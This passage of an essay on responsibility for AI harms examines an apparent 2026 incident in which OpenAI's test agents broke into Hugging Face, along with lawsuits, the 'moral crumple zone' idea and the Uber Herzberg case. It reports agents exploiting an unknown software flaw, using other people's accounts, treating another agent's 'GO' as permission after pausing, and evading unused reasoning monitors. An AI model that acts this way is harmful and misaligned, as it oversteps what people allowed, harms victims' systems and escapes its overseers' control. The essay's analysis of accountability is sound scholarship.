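Other companies were also in the chain, because the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used but had not written, and used other people's accounts on several online services. But responsibility is easier to assign here than in the clinic's case, because OpenAI set the task, trained the models and ran the test, which made it delegator, seller and model developer at once.

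### Could OpenAI have prevented it?

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and described how its models had found new ways into other systems. A Lawfare commentary objects that this account presents the failure as a sign of the models' capability rather than as negligence. OpenAI's description of the agents' skill does resemble Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines.

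OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes that excuse hard to accept. OpenAI admits that the incident "should never have occurred". It already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A company that tests models for their ability to break into computers, with safeguards reduced, should expect them to try, even though no one could have foreseen the exact route the agents took.

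The problem of many hands describes the failure better, because knowledge and control were in different parts of the same company. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about it and allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which is close to what Thompson recommends. But its account mentions only "an internal team" and leaders it does not name, and Thompson criticized the report on the September 11 attacks for the same omission.

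It is even harder to find a single responsible agent. The agents had separate tasks but shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued, though no human had given it permission. Several agents refused to take part, and some even interfered with the transfer of private data.

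OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is true of the break-in, but people directed the test, chose its safeguards and restarted it after the outage. Investigators who traced the agents' cooperation to its start might find an agent that left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file. That would help explain how the agents learned to work together, but it would be strange to blame that agent.

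### Who has asked OpenAI to answer

OpenAI answered in the sense of explaining what happened. It published a technical report, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, and gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, the access they needed to write their own report. It also delayed some training and offered Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded the agents' full traces and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI's August account quotes short extracts from the agents' messages but mentions no payment. Delangue said Hugging Face, the main victim, would not sue "at this time", so it has not taken the matter to court.

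A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition's letter told OpenAI to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Alabama followed with a subpoena.

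California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state claims that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

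These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If one does, it will probably have to decide how specifically a defendant must foresee a harm to be liable for it, a question on which Matthias's critics and defenders disagree.

Lawyers disagree about what other claims could succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. He expects negligence to be easier to prove next time, since companies can no longer call such an incident unforeseeable. By then, Anthropic had also disclosed that its own models had broken into three websites during tests.

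### When the nearest person takes the blame

No individual has publicly taken the blame for the Hugging Face incident. In older cases with automated systems, someone often did, usually the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the person had little control over what the system did.

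One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They made the accident worse by acting on that belief, and much of the blame fell on them. The message telling the clinic's manager that the duplicates were gone was similar, because it showed only that the agents had finished, not that they had been right.

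The case of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed in Arizona in 2018, shows how blame can be divided. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her as she crossed a road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

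Vasquez bore some of the blame, since the job was to watch the road. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber knew this when it gave the task to one person. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family, and Vasquez got a criminal record.

Air Canada and Google similarly argued, in effect, that users should have checked the answers they were given. That would have shifted responsibility to the people who knew least about how the systems worked, and neither company succeeded. The clinic's manager is more exposed to this argument than a customer, because the manager set the task and accepted the result. An approval button would increase that exposure, since the seller could cite the manager's click as evidence of approval.

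Elish's idea also complicates Thompson's advice to name individuals. If OpenAI had named the people who saw the message board in May, the public might have blamed them for not objecting more forcefully, even though others had decided to run the tests without monitoring. A good inquiry would name the people who made the important decisions, including senior staff, and ask what each could have stopped.

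### No ruling yet on a chain of companies

No court appears to have ruled on a harm caused by a chain of AI agents from several companies. The closest decisions concern ordinary suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed it part of the work of rejecting candidates. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated. But if the theory holds, a supplier that makes decisions for its customers could also be liable for those decisions.

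The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Moffatt pursued a claim worth a few hundred dollars, which most people would have dropped. The German publishers had lawyers. Hugging Face had the staff and software to detect an intruder, and OpenAI then identified itself. A patient who misses an appointment may get an apology and a new date without anyone looking into the cause. Companies often settle larger claims in private.

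Court rulings are especially poor evidence about responsibility gaps, because a lawsuit needs a defendant. If nobody can work out whose agent caused a harm, or each company can show that it took reasonable care, the victim will often have no one worth suing, so no court will rule on the case. News reports, by contrast, overrepresent dramatic incidents, because journalists cover an AI that breaks into another company and not the thousands that work normally. These cases show that a company sometimes has to answer for its AI, but we can't use them to estimate how often no one does.
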